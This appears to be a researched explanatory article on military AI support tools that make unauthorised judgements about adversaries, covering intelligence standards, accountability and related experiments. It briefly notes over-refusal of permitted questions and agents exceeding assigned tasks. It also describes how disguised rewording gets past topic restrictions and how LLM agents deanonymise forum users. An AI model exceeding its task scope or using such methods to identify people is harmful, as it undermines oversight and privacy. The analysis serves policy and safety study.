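# Military AI tools that produce intelligence assessments outside their mandate

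## What an intelligence assessment is and who may produce one

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many tasks outside intelligence, such as forecasting demand for spare parts, scheduling repairs, planning supply routes and drafting memos. Systems authorised for a function other than intelligence may be called support tools. Some of them can also produce judgements about an adversary, for instance that it is short of fuel or will probably attack a port next week. Military headquarters ordinarily leave such judgements to intelligence staff, who are trained and authorised to make them and whose superiors review the result. When a logistics tool produces such a judgement and a commander relies on it, there may be nobody who was responsible for checking it, correcting it or answering for it. No known public record shows that a military decision was based on an unauthorised assessment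 by a logistics or maintenance system. The concern is based on what the software can do, on experiments, and on earlier episodes in which people outside intelligence did intelligence work.

### Data, reported fact and assessment

An intelligence assessment is a reasoned judgement about the situation, capability or intention of an adversary or other outside actor. It differs from the data and reported facts it is based on. In an invented naval example, a tracking record that gives one tanker's position, speed and draught at 06:40 is data. "Four tankers unloaded at the adversary's northern naval base between Monday and Thursday" is a reported fact. It may be wrong, but someone with better records could establish whether it is. "The adversary is probably stocking fuel for a naval operation this month" is an assessment. Whoever makes it has to assume that the fuel is for ships and not for heating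 the base, and that four tankers in a week is unusual.

The US rules on this distinction are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The directive, usually called ICD 203 (Intelligence Community Directive 203), defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions". It does not define "assessment" separately and uses the word alongside "judgment".

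A single adverb can turn a statement of fact into a judgement. Gerald McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, gives a hypothetical case from counter-espionage in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), a report he wrote during a fellowship at Harvard. A surveillance team notes that a suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way up a one-way street and pulled over at the roadside. Summarising this as driving "evasively" adds a conclusion, since a lost or drunk driver might have done the same things. McMahon wants any AI tool that summarises such reports to be able to keep to the observed facts. If the tool does characterise the driving, he wants it to mark the characterisation as such and cite a source on what counter-surveillance driving looks like. He derives these requirements from the text of the directive and does not report testing any tool against them.

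### The intelligence staff and its neighbours

A large military headquarters divides its staff by function. In American joint commands, which combine several services, the intelligence section (J2) works out what an adversary has and what it is likely to do. The logistics section (J4) supplies the command's own forces with fuel and ammunition and arranges transport and repairs.

Logisticians have to consider the enemy, because a convoy plan depends on whether the road will come under attack. Ordinarily, the logistics staff (J4) takes that judgement from the intelligence staff (J2) and plans around it. Everyone remains free to think about the adversary, but the J2 makes the judgement and vouches for it.

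One practical reason for the arrangement is that intelligence staffs see classified reporting from several kinds of source, while supply records mostly describe a military's own forces. Analysts also learn to ask whether an adversary planted the evidence, which supply staff rarely need to consider. A planner who has already chosen a route also has some incentive to judge it safe.

The written standards, though, came out of a failure by the professionals. As McMahon recounts, the intelligence agencies' faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes led Congress to legislate in 2004. The act required ODNI to give a named person or body responsibility for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, politically independent, based on all available sources and produced by proper analytic method. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence community's public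 website, the resulting standards date from 2007, and the Director of National Intelligence approved them again in January 2015 and June 2023. This history is a reason not to assume that an assessment is sound because it comes from the J2. Training and authority did not prevent the 2002 error, and the reforms added a common set of rules that other people can use to check an analyst's work.

### The content of ICD 203

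ICD 203 contains five analytic standards. Analysts must be objective, which includes being aware of their own assumptions and giving weight to contrary information. They must not shape a finding to suit a policy or an audience. They must deliver it while the recipient can still act on it. They must use all the relevant intelligence available and identify what is missing. The fifth standard is a bundle of nine rules of method, or "tradecraft":

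1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods.
2. Express the uncertainty of the main judgements and explain where it comes from.
3. Keep intelligence information apart from assumptions and judgements.
4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Show why the matter is relevant to the reader and what it implies.
6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front.
7. State whether a judgement has changed since the last product on the topic, and why.
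8. Make the most accurate judgement possible, without dodging hard ones for fear of being wrong.
9. Use maps, charts and images where they help.

The rule on uncertainty requires an analyst who expresses a likelihood in words to choose from one of two fixed sets of terms, in which each term corresponds to a range of probability.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
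| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence in a judgement depends on how much source material there is, how good it is, and how well the analyst understands the subject. It is separate from the likelihood of the event. An analyst whose only evidence is one untested informant can judge, with low confidence, that an attack is very likely. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. A bare "72 per cent" from a forecasting model would give the likelihood at most. The reader would not know whether the figure was based on ten years of good records or a handful of doubtful ones.

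Under the rule on alternatives, the analyst must set out and weigh plausible rival explanations, especially where uncertainty is large or an improbable event would do great damage. The tankers at the northern base, for example, might be there for ordinary winter restocking, a late delivery, or a show staged for foreign satellites. The analyst should also name indicators that would make one explanation more likely, such as ammunition ships arriving after the tankers. Under the related rule on separating information from judgement, if an argument depends on one assumption, the product should state that assumption and explain what follows if it is false.

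A separate ODNI directive, ICD 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), covers sourcing. The analyst must add a numbered endnote wherever the text cites a source or a particular judgement depends on one. The note gives the source's originator, date and classification, and an identifier precise enough for a reader to retrieve the document. It should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. Where a source's quality affects a judgement, the analyst briefly describes that quality, including factors such as the age of the information, the source's access and motives, and the possibility of deception. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the whole source base, including its weaknesses and any conflicts between sources.

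If a source may disappear or change, as a web page or a telephone call does, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. If a crisis or a unit-level military operation leaves no time for full sourcing, the agency can issue the product without it but must reissue the product with its sources within 30 days.

ICD 203 does not mention AI. McMahon thinks its requirement to describe "methodologies" could extend to noting an AI tool's role in a product, but he notes that analysts may not know that a tool generated the findings they build on. That problem would be worse if the findings came from a logistics office. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes beside ICD 206 a supplementary standard on publicly and commercially available information, ICS 206-01. According to Pangea Research, a secondary source, this standard tells analysts how to document their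 use of an AI tool, but only for open-source work.

### Accountability as a duty

ICD 203 also shows that accountability for an assessment means someone has a duty to check it, correct it and answer for it. The head of each intelligence agency must run a programme that reviews products against the directive's standards, make sure that analysts receive training in those standards every year, and designate a person or office to respond when analysts raise concerns. ODNI reviews products across the agencies and prepares its findings for Congress. An ombuds, a senior official who holds no other post in ODNI, can open inquiries into bias or political pressure. The seventh tradecraft rule partly provides for correction by requiring analysts to tell readers when they change a major judgement.

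McMahon's proposed amendment would state that the duty to answer also covers AI-assisted work. Analysts who use generative AI would have to form an independent judgement and be able to explain the reasoning and evidence behind it and their confidence in it.

General statements of responsibility achieve less. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on it states that "commanders, directors, and agency heads remain accountable" at every level for meeting its obligations. This identifies the leaders who are accountable, but not who must read a particular tool's output and catch its mistakes. An accountability gap exists where people rely on an output that no one is responsible for checking.

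### Tool, user and organisation

A mandate covers the purpose for which someone approved a tool and the authority of the unit and the person using it. An assessment therefore falls outside the mandate if the tool was not approved for that purpose, or if either the unit or the person lacks the authority to produce it.

The tool may not be approved for the purpose. Suppose a J2 analyst takes a model built to predict breakdowns in friendly aircraft and uses it to estimate how many sorties an enemy air force can fly. The analyst is authorized to make the estimate, but nobody has tested the model on foreign aircraft and maintenance practices.

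The user may have no intelligence role. For example, a supply officer might ask a chatbot that the department has approved for general office work whether the adversary will strike a certain port, then put the answer in a planning brief. The fault may have little to do with the software, because the officer has no training in the standards and perhaps no access to the reporting that would contradict the answer.

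An organisation may also have no intelligence authority. For example, a supply agency without an intelligence component might start circulating a weekly forecast of enemy attacks on shipping, and other commands might come to depend on it. Even if every employee is careful and the model is good, the agency has no authority to issue the forecast, and the review requirements of ICD 203, which binds the intelligence community, do not apply to it.

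These three problems can occur together, but they need different remedies. Testing and approving a tool for a new use does not train its user, and training the user does not give the agency authority it lacked. None of these problems makes the assessment false. An unauthorised forecast may turn out better than the J2's, but its recipients have no reliable way to know that beforehand.

### The systems in question

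US law defines AI broadly. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* reproduces the definition, which describes a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that humans define. The definition doesn't depend on what is being predicted, so it covers both systems that forecast stocks and systems that forecast enemy movements.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in new official documents, for the same technologies as before. Earlier regulations and contracts may keep the old term, and existing rules on AI remain in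 force. The Defense Department, also called the "Department of War" since 2025, has therefore renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean hypothetical systems that surpass human intelligence in general, and the order does not mark such an advance.

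Four kinds of system matter for intelligence assessments. One is a forecasting model, which predicts a quantity from past records, such as the number of engine parts a squadron will need next month. The forecast involves an adversary only if enemy behaviour is among the inputs or is part of what the model predicts, as with expected losses on a route.

A decision-support system gathers, interprets or ranks information for a human who decides. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which Vincent describes as the Pentagon's flagship platform for command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence. Maven's purpose includes making judgements about an adversary. A program that ranks supply routes by cost and delay also supports decisions, but such judgements are outside its purpose, even though a "threat" column would look natural on its screen.

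Unless its operator adds restrictions, a general-purpose language model will respond to plain-language requests on almost any subject, so an officer who has one for drafting memos can also ask it about enemy intentions. It replies in fluent prose, which looks more like a finished assessment than a number or a ranking does.

An agent is usually a language model that operates other software, such as databases, search and mail, over many steps to reach a goal that a person has set. It may make an assessment at an intermediate step and leave it out of the final output. For example, an agent asked to reroute a fuel convoy might read incident reports, treat a certain bridge as a likely target, and return only the new route. The logistics officer who approves that route would be relying on a judgement about the adversary that they had not seen.

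## How a logistics or maintenance tool comes to make judgements about an adversary

An agent that steers a convoy away from a bridge has made a judgement about the enemy that nobody asked for. Other support tools can make such judgements in at least five ways. The task may require an estimate of the enemy. A fault in a force's own equipment may be the result of enemy action. Records that are harmless individually may reveal something about an adversary when software combines them. A shared platform may hold both logistics and intelligence data. And a general-purpose language model will usually answer questions about the enemy. US Army doctrine documents the need for enemy estimates in supply planning, and in some historical cases people had to decide whether a fault meant an attack. The other three ways are mostly inferred from how the software works, with some test results for language models.

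### Tasks that need an estimate of the enemy

Ammunition supply is the clearest case. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the steps for resupplying artillery, based on a US Army field manual. Planners first forecast how much ammunition the guns will need, using the tempo of operations, the planned targets and the "enemy situation". Later they plan the deliveries, which requires knowing the state of the roads and the threats to them. A unit that expects an attack will fire more than one that expects a quiet week, so a forecast that ignored the enemy would be inaccurate. The paper proposes extending the Maven platform to do much of this work, with a live route map and a draft ammunition order that updates itself as fire plans change. This tool does not exist, though parts of it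 may be in development.

A route-planning tool can take the number of lorries and the length of a journey from records or measurements, but its estimate of the chance of an ambush is a judgement about what an enemy will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool compares two roads for a convoy of 20 lorries. It puts the chance of an ambush at 10 per cent on the short road and 1 per cent on the long road, and assumes that an ambush would destroy 30 per cent of the convoy. The expected loss is 20 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.6 lorries, on the short road and 0.06 lorries on the long road, which takes four hours more. The tool weighs the extra expected loss of about half a lorry against the extra four hours and recommends a road.

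Whether the tool is making a judgement about the adversary depends on where the 10 per cent came from. If the intelligence staff (J2) supplied it, the tool is passing on an assessment that somebody vouches for. If the developers had the tool calculate it from past incidents, the tool is making the assessment, possibly by a poor method. Convoys avoid roads they believe are dangerous, so those roads have few recorded ambushes and the model may rate them as safe. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in maintenance records. When a machine fails catastrophically, its data are often lost with it, so the model learns least about the worst failures.

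Wood and colleagues also point out that in a war of attrition a force might sensibly give only basic maintenance to vehicles it expects to lose soon, and that an algorithm might not adapt well to this change. The obvious fix would be to give the algorithm a figure for expected losses, but then the maintenance schedule would depend on an estimate of the enemy too.

Logisticians have always estimated threats, and not only for ammunition. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists managing "force protection" among the tasks of logistics, although it puts the analysis of adversary capabilities under a separate heading, information management. A route planner should be allowed to consider ambushes. But a supply officer who pencilled "risky after dark" beside a road was making a judgement for one plan,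 could explain it, and could ring the intelligence staff (J2) if in doubt. Software can apply one judgement to every convoy in a theatre, and it stores the result as a number in a database where people who have never met the officer can find it. It may also attract less scrutiny, as Grand-Clément suggests that AI in preparatory tasks is sometimes less controversial than AI in target selection because it is less visible.

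The objection is right that a threat estimate inside a logistics tool is not improper in itself, but it does not address cases where other staffs begin to use the estimate outside the logistics plan and treat it as knowledge of the enemy.

### Faults that may be enemy action

Jamming, sabotage and cyberattack often first appear as equipment faults. A maintenance tool records these faults, checks whether there are more than usual, groups them by place and time, and looks for a common cause. If the causes it considers include hostile action, its diagnosis is also an assessment of an adversary.

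In late 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the American nuclear command had minutes to decide whether a loss of communications meant an attack or an equipment failure. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) reports that a signal board at Strategic Air Command in Omaha indicated trouble at the radar stations that watched for missiles over the Arctic. Officers tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found the lines dead. Both explanations seemed unlikely, because intelligence had no reports of Soviet preparations and the circuits had so many duplicates that in theory they could not all fail together. General Thomas Power ordered the bombers to the runways but did not let them take off. Communications came back after a little over four minutes. The fault was at a point where the backup lines ran together. *Threatening Coincidence*, a note from Germany's Konrad Adenauer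 Foundation (KAS), attributes the failure to an AT&T switch in Colorado.

The mistake was to treat the lines as independent. Suppose each of three lines fails on one day in a thousand. If they are independent, all three fail on the same day only once in a billion days, and an attack looks like the better explanation. If they all pass through one switch, they all fail whenever the switch does. A maintenance model that treats faults in separate vehicles as independent will make the same mistake when the vehicles share a part.

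Sometimes a different office has the innocent explanation. In 1967 a solar storm disturbed American warning radars and caused a military alert. In a CBS News account, a researcher named Knipp says operators at the air defence command, NORAD, were asking what was going on while its solar forecasters were still studying the data. Somebody had to connect the two groups by phone and teletype.

A later scare, in which a communications fault affected 50 American missile sites, was resolved more smoothly. According to American Forces Press Service's *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, security forces surveyed every site with cameras and spent several hours inspecting each one in person. Officials reported no sign of malice, and the cause appeared to be a launch control centre that had transmitted in the wrong time slot. The people who suspected an attack could send someone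 to look, whereas a maintenance tool can only use the data it has to compare the explanations its developers gave it.

### Harmless records in combination

Security officers have long worried about aggregation, in which individually harmless records are combined and reveal something none of them shows alone. In a report on generative AI in the US military, the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gives the example of a satellite image of a field. The image may need no classification by itself, but combining it with the date, time, location and orbit of the satellite may produce something highly classified. The institute warns that badly implemented generative tools can complicate the problem, particularly tools that retrieve passages from stores of sensitive but unclassified documents and pass them to a language model.

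A tool can produce an assessment of an adversary by combining routine records. For example, a purchasing tool searching for turbine bearings for a navy's ships might find that three suppliers now quote 14 weeks for delivery instead of four. Customs data might show large shipments of the same bearing to a port in an adversary's country, and a haulier might have no heavy trailers free near that port's shipyard until March. Each record is about price or delivery, but together they suggest that the adversary is overhauling warships in a hurry. A tool that has to predict when bearings will be available again may rely on an explanation like this, whether or not it displays one.

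The explanation could be wrong, since a ferry company might be refitting its fleet. Aggregation complicates accountability because the combined judgement has no owner who can correct it, even though each individual record does. The haulier knows about its trailers but doesn't know that it has contributed to an estimate of naval readiness.

### Logistics and intelligence data on one platform

Older supply systems could be used to infer little about an enemy because they contained hardly any data about one. The newer decision-support systems that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe take in intelligence reports, imagery and social media along with weather, logistics and readiness data, and correlate them in one continuously updated "knowledge base". The software draws on this same data for every user but tailors what it shows to each. A logistics planner sees which units are likely to run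 short and how to resupply them, while a theatre commander sees unusual behaviour by the adversary, an assessment of the risk and suggestions for deterring it.

A logistics tool can easily come to make judgements about an adversary, since users of these systems can design their own dashboards. A supply officer who wants to know why convoys are late may add a layer of incident reports to the map, then a column ranking the roads by the likelihood of attack. Other people may then find the column useful. This would be drift, the gradual use of a tool for a purpose nobody approved. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a cycle that makes drift more likely, in which more data allow better tools and better tools make users want still more data.

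There are good reasons to join the data up. Much of what a planner needs is in spreadsheets and slides held by small units, which treat it as administrative, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that in modern war "it is warfighting information". A convoy planner is better off with the J2's current view of a road than with last week's. Platforms can also filter what they share according to classification and each recipient's need to know. Those controls determine which records a supply officer may read, but not whether the officer may use them to draw conclusions about the enemy.

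### General-purpose models, and what narrow models cannot do

A general-purpose language model, such as those the Defense Department offers its staff through GenAI.mil, can make judgements about an adversary whenever a user asks about one, even without a threat column or special data feed. A developer can instruct the model to keep to one subject, but the instruction may not work.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refuse questions outside their assigned job. They turned each model into 21 single-purpose assistants by giving it written instructions on what to answer, what to refuse and what to say when a question was out of scope. They then asked the assistants 3,351 general-knowledge questions unrelated to their jobs, both plainly and in a version that another language model had reworded to look like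 part of the assistant's job.

Meta's Llama-3.3, in English, refused 70 per cent of the plain questions and 4 per cent of the disguised ones. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen-3 refused 99 per cent of the plain questions but only 29 per cent of the disguised ones. A model from the French company Mistral refused 76 per cent of the disguised questions, but also refused about 27 per cent of the questions it was supposed to answer. Lei and colleagues found that prompts reminding a model of its instructions or of the actual question improved the refusal rates, sometimes by a lot.

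These models are from 2025 or earlier and were tested on a standard set of exam questions, so the figures don't show how often a current military assistant would speculate about an enemy. They do show that the wording of a question matters a great deal. A supply officer's question would resemble the disguised kind even if nobody meant to disguise it. For example, "Which of these depots should I leave empty in case of an air strike?" is about both stock and the enemy, and an instruction to stick to logistics does not clearly exclude it.

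Users cannot prompt a gearbox model into discussing air strikes, however, so it may seem unfair to group the two kinds of software together. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that criticisms of one type of military AI often do not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. The maintenance data they describe include engine temperatures, stresses on the airframe, exposure to weather, manufacturers' specifications and repair logs, none of which are about an enemy. If anything, they worry about the opposite weakness, that a model trained on the past will "lack imagination" when an adversary changes the circumstances.

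The objection is sound for language models' free-ranging answers, and it also answers the other criticisms of most maintenance models. A model with no category for hostile action cannot report any, so it will attribute the effects of jamming to wear and tear. But this gives engineers a good reason to add the category, since a workshop that replaces working receivers during jamming wastes parts and does not fix the problem. Once they have added it, a narrow model can make one kind of judgement about an enemy. It cannot discuss that judgement or answer a follow-up question, which arguably makes it worse than a language model for the person reading the screen.

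A language model can be narrow too. Wood and colleagues think GAMECHANGER, a Defense Department application, avoids many of the usual problems because it mainly finds policy documents and writes little text of its own. The judgements a system can express depend on its categories and its data as well as on the type of model.

### An invented example: faults on one supply route

This example and its numbers are invented. A maintenance tool monitors the satellite-navigation receivers in lorries on several supply routes. One week it records a cluster of faults on a single route. Its developers have given it two explanations to compare, jamming and ordinary failure. Before looking at the faults, they put the chance of jamming on any one route in any one week at 10 per cent, a figure statisticians call a prior. They expect such a cluster 60 per cent of the time when there is jamming and 3 per cent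 of the time when there is none.

Imagine 1,000 such weeks. Jamming occurs in 100 of them and produces 60 clusters. The 900 weeks without jamming produce 27. So of 87 clusters, 60 are due to jamming, which is 69 per cent. The same calculation in the form known as Bayes' rule is:

P(jamming given a cluster) = (0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.03) = 0.060 ÷ 0.087 ≈ 0.69

On the scale that ODNI prescribes for analysts, 69 per cent is "likely".

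Someone from the stores section then mentions that receivers sometimes come in faulty batches. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any week that the lorries on a route have parts from a faulty batch, and that such a batch produces a cluster 60 per cent of the time, as jamming does. For simplicity, assume the two never coincide. Then 85 per cent of weeks have neither, and the chance of a cluster in those weeks is still 3 per cent.

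| Explanation | Weeks in 1,000 | Chance of a cluster | Clusters | Share of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 100 | 60% | 60 | 52% |
| Faulty parts batch | 50 | 60% | 30 | 26% |
| Neither | 850 | 3% | 25.5 | 22% |

The probability of jamming falls to 52 per cent, a "roughly even chance", although the faults on the road are the same. The first calculation assumed that clusters appear in 3 per cent of weeks without jamming. That figure was supposed to cover every cause except jamming, but it left out bad batches. With bad batches included, clusters appear in 55.5 of the 900 weeks without jamming, or about 6 per cent, twice what the developers assumed.

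The first answer left out the parts batch as a possible explanation, along with the indicators that would point to it. An intelligence analyst who issued that answer would have broken the fourth of ODNI's tradecraft rules, which requires analysis of alternatives. The logistics section is not subject to the rule, but this omission is the kind of mistake the rule is meant to prevent.

In this case the indicators would be easy to check. If all the faulty receivers came in one delivery, a bad batch of parts becomes more likely. Jamming becomes more likely if receivers of different makes failed on the same stretch of road and recovered once the lorries had left it. A solar storm would probably also have affected the other routes.

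The 52 per cent figure is right given these three explanations and these priors, but halving the prior for jamming to 5 per cent, and giving the difference to "neither", lowers the result to 34 per cent, or "unlikely". That prior is an estimate of how often the enemy jams supply routes. Before the tool could process a single fault, its developers therefore had to make a judgement about the adversary that the J2 was better placed to make.

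### From the dashboard to the commander's briefing

Suppose the tool never receives the data on the parts batches, and its estimated probability of jamming stays at 69 per cent. Its database holds that figure, the fault records and the two explanations it compared, but the dashboard shows only an amber triangle and the words "probable jamming". A logistics officer writes in the daily report that jamming on the northern route is delaying deliveries. The officer preparing the commander's briefing condenses a dozen such reports and puts a jamming symbol on the map, which the commander takes to mean that the enemy is jamming the route. Nothing on the map indicates that a maintenance tool inferred this from broken receivers, or that it calculated a 31 per cent chance of some other cause.

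Each person in this chain shortened the message for a reader with less time, and none of them need have been careless. Under ODNI's rule on accuracy, the message a customer receives should be the one the analyst intended to send, but here there was no analyst and nobody intended to send an assessment.

Professional analysts have failed to convey uncertainty in much the same way. PBS's *Intelligence Failures Background Report* carries 2004 remarks by John McLaughlin, then a senior CIA official, on the faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. He called it a significant error to have published the short summary at the front without sufficient caveats. The full text set out the doubts and dissents at greater length, but apparently not everyone read it. Doubtful readers could at least consult that text, whereas a commander's staff may have no fuller assessment to consult when they see a symbol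 on a map.

Decision-support software could make this worse or better. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the automatic writing of situation updates and mission reports among its functions, so a tool's output might reach a report without anyone retyping it and having a chance to question it. They also warn that users may check less because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything". But the existing practice of copying figures between spreadsheets and slides also handles sourcing poorly. A platform could keep a link from the jamming symbol back to the fault records, with the 69 per cent and the rejected explanation attached, though this would help only if developers chose to build the link and staff opened it.

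Once the source of a guess has been lost, later reports based on that guess can seem to confirm it. The intelligence staff (J2) read the logistics report and enter "jamming reported, northern route" in their own summary, which the shared platform then takes in. The maintenance tool, or a language model that somebody has asked about the route, now finds an intelligence report of jamming alongside the cluster of faults, and the two appear to agree, although both come from the same broken receivers.

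In the tool's first calculation, a cluster of faults is 20 times as probable with jamming as without it (60 per cent against 3). If the tool then starts from a 69 per cent probability of jamming and treats the J2's summary as fresh evidence of equal strength, it applies the factor of 20 again and reaches 98 per cent, or "almost certain" on ODNI's scale, although nobody has learned anything new about the road. If the tool had also considered the parts batch as an explanation, counting the cluster twice would have raised the probability of jamming only from 52 to 66 per cent. No number of repetitions could raise it beyond two-thirds, because a bad batch accounts for the faults equally well. Considering alternatives therefore gives some protection against circular evidence, but not enough.

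The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised a related fault in the Iraq estimate. In the text that the Acronym Institute reproduces, the committee found "a few significant instances" in which analysts built assessments on earlier judgements without carrying the uncertainties forward. The committee called this "layering", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. Layering hides the weakness of the earliest judgements, and circular reporting counts the same evidence twice. A reader can detect either by tracing a claim to its origin. An intelligence analyst who followed the rule to cite the most original usable source would have to write "maintenance tool, inferred from receiver faults" in the endnote, and the apparent agreement would disappear.

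Real confirmation has to come from another source. A U.S. Senate committee print from around 1980 describes how the American missile warning system first detected the heat of a rocket motor by satellite, then looked for the missile itself with ground radar, which relies on a different physical phenomenon. On the northern route, a radio team could provide that sort of evidence by picking up the jamming signal and taking a bearing on the transmitter.

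## What experiments show about machine inference and human reliance on it

How much a commander should trust the jamming symbol depends on how well software infers things that no record states, and on whether the people reading its output would catch a mistake. Researchers have tested both, mostly with civilian data and civilian volunteers.

### Personal details from forum posts

Some of the early evidence comes from research on privacy. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could infer personal facts that people had not meant to reveal. In one example, a forum user complains about getting stuck at a junction on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. Although the comment is about traffic, much as a haulier's record is about trailers, it reveals the writer's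 location.

The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They read the profiles themselves and inferred what they could about each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They also rated how sure they were of each label and how hard it had been to infer, and all this took about 112 hours. They then gave the comments to nine models and scored the answers against the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of.

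GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5 per cent of cases, and one of its first three guesses matched in 95.2 per cent. It was most accurate on sex (98 per cent) and least accurate on income (about 63 per cent). The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51 per cent and the largest scored 66 per cent. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times faster.

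Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that deletes place names, ages, organisations and the like, but GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent. Its accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for details that people had stated more or less outright, but by only 14 points for those that took reasoning to infer. A security officer who strips the sensitive words out of supply records might likewise find that this does less to prevent the subtler inferences.

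The 85.5 per cent figure measures agreement with the researchers' own reading of the profiles, since they had no independent record of who the writers were. It covers only details that a human reader could infer with some confidence, so it does not show how often GPT-4 would produce an answer for a profile that contained no clue. That matters for a maintenance tool because most fault logs presumably contain no trace of an enemy.

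### Facts spread across training data

GPT-4 had the comments in its prompt, but a model can also learn a fact that no single training document contains. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) demonstrated this by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on a small, specialised set of examples.

In their clearest experiment, researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on about 5,000 examples per city. The examples gave only distances and compass directions between a labelled city and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some random error added. The researchers then asked which country City 50337 was in, or what people ate there, without showing the models the distances again. The models named the right country, city or food much more often than expected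 by chance.

Four other tasks gave similar results. For example, models trained on the outcomes of single coin tosses could state whether the coin was biased, and models trained on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could sometimes write down the function. But Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they gave to both.

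They also put up to 200 of the examples directly in GPT-3.5's prompt, and it did worse, essentially failing the city task. But they did not let it reason in writing before answering, as many later models do, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model could infer from a page of stock records.

The fine-tuning result bears on military tools that contractors train on a force's own records. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a model on ten years of delivery times to ports around an adversary's coast. The model might then answer questions as though it knew which port the adversary's navy uses for repairs. An analyst who tried to trace the claim would find no record containing it, and so would have no document to cite under ODNI's rule on endnotes. No one has shown that this happens with supply data, and a model trained on delivery times might equally learn something false. Treutlein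 and colleagues worry that people can't easily monitor what a model learns when it isn't written down anywhere in the training data.

### Matching separate sets of records

By 2026, researchers had moved from guessing a writer's attributes to identifying the writer. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers had a model summarise each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 251 people, 226 of them correctly. It therefore identified 67 per cent of the 338 users (its recall), and 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct (its precision). Each search cost between one and four dollars.

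Some agents have gone beyond their assigned tasks, which could produce assessments nobody requested, but this agent only had to follow its instructions.

For larger collections, Lermen and colleagues built a process closer to aggregation. One model extracts identifying details from the text, and a search step finds the most similar profiles in a second database. A model then compares the shortlisted profiles in detail, and a final step attaches a confidence score so that the user can discard doubtful matches. At a setting where 99 per cent of the matches were right, the process linked 45.1 per cent of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles. At the same precision, an older statistical method linked 0.1 per cent, and the search step without the detailed comparison linked 4.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from that comparison. The process linked only 2.8 per cent at that precision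 when it had to match two halves of a Reddit user's activity in different film communities.

The main results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their real name may not be trying to hide. Those people's posts may also contain more clues than most. A more realistic test used interview transcripts from 33 scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent identified nine of the scientists, by the researchers' own judgement, and gave two answers that looked wrong.

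Everyone in the Hacker News test had a LinkedIn profile to find. Lermen and colleagues warn that if few of the people in a search have a match, most of the names returned may be wrong. Suppose that only 100 out of 1,000 people have a profile to find, and that the agent performs as it did in the test, naming a wrong person about 7.4 per cent of the time whether or not the person sought has a profile. It would produce 67 right names and 74 wrong ones, and its precision would fall from 90 per cent to just under half.

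The same arithmetic applied to the jamming example, where the result depended on how often the enemy jams supply routes. A purchasing tool that attributes late bearings to a naval build-up would face the same problem as the agent with few people to find, because bearings are late for many reasons and an adversary is seldom one of them. A test in which an adversary caused every delay would make the tool look far more accurate than it was.

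### Errors of fact

Inferences about an adversary also need background facts, such as how many ships a port can repair at once. Language models sometimes make up such facts, which researchers call hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied.

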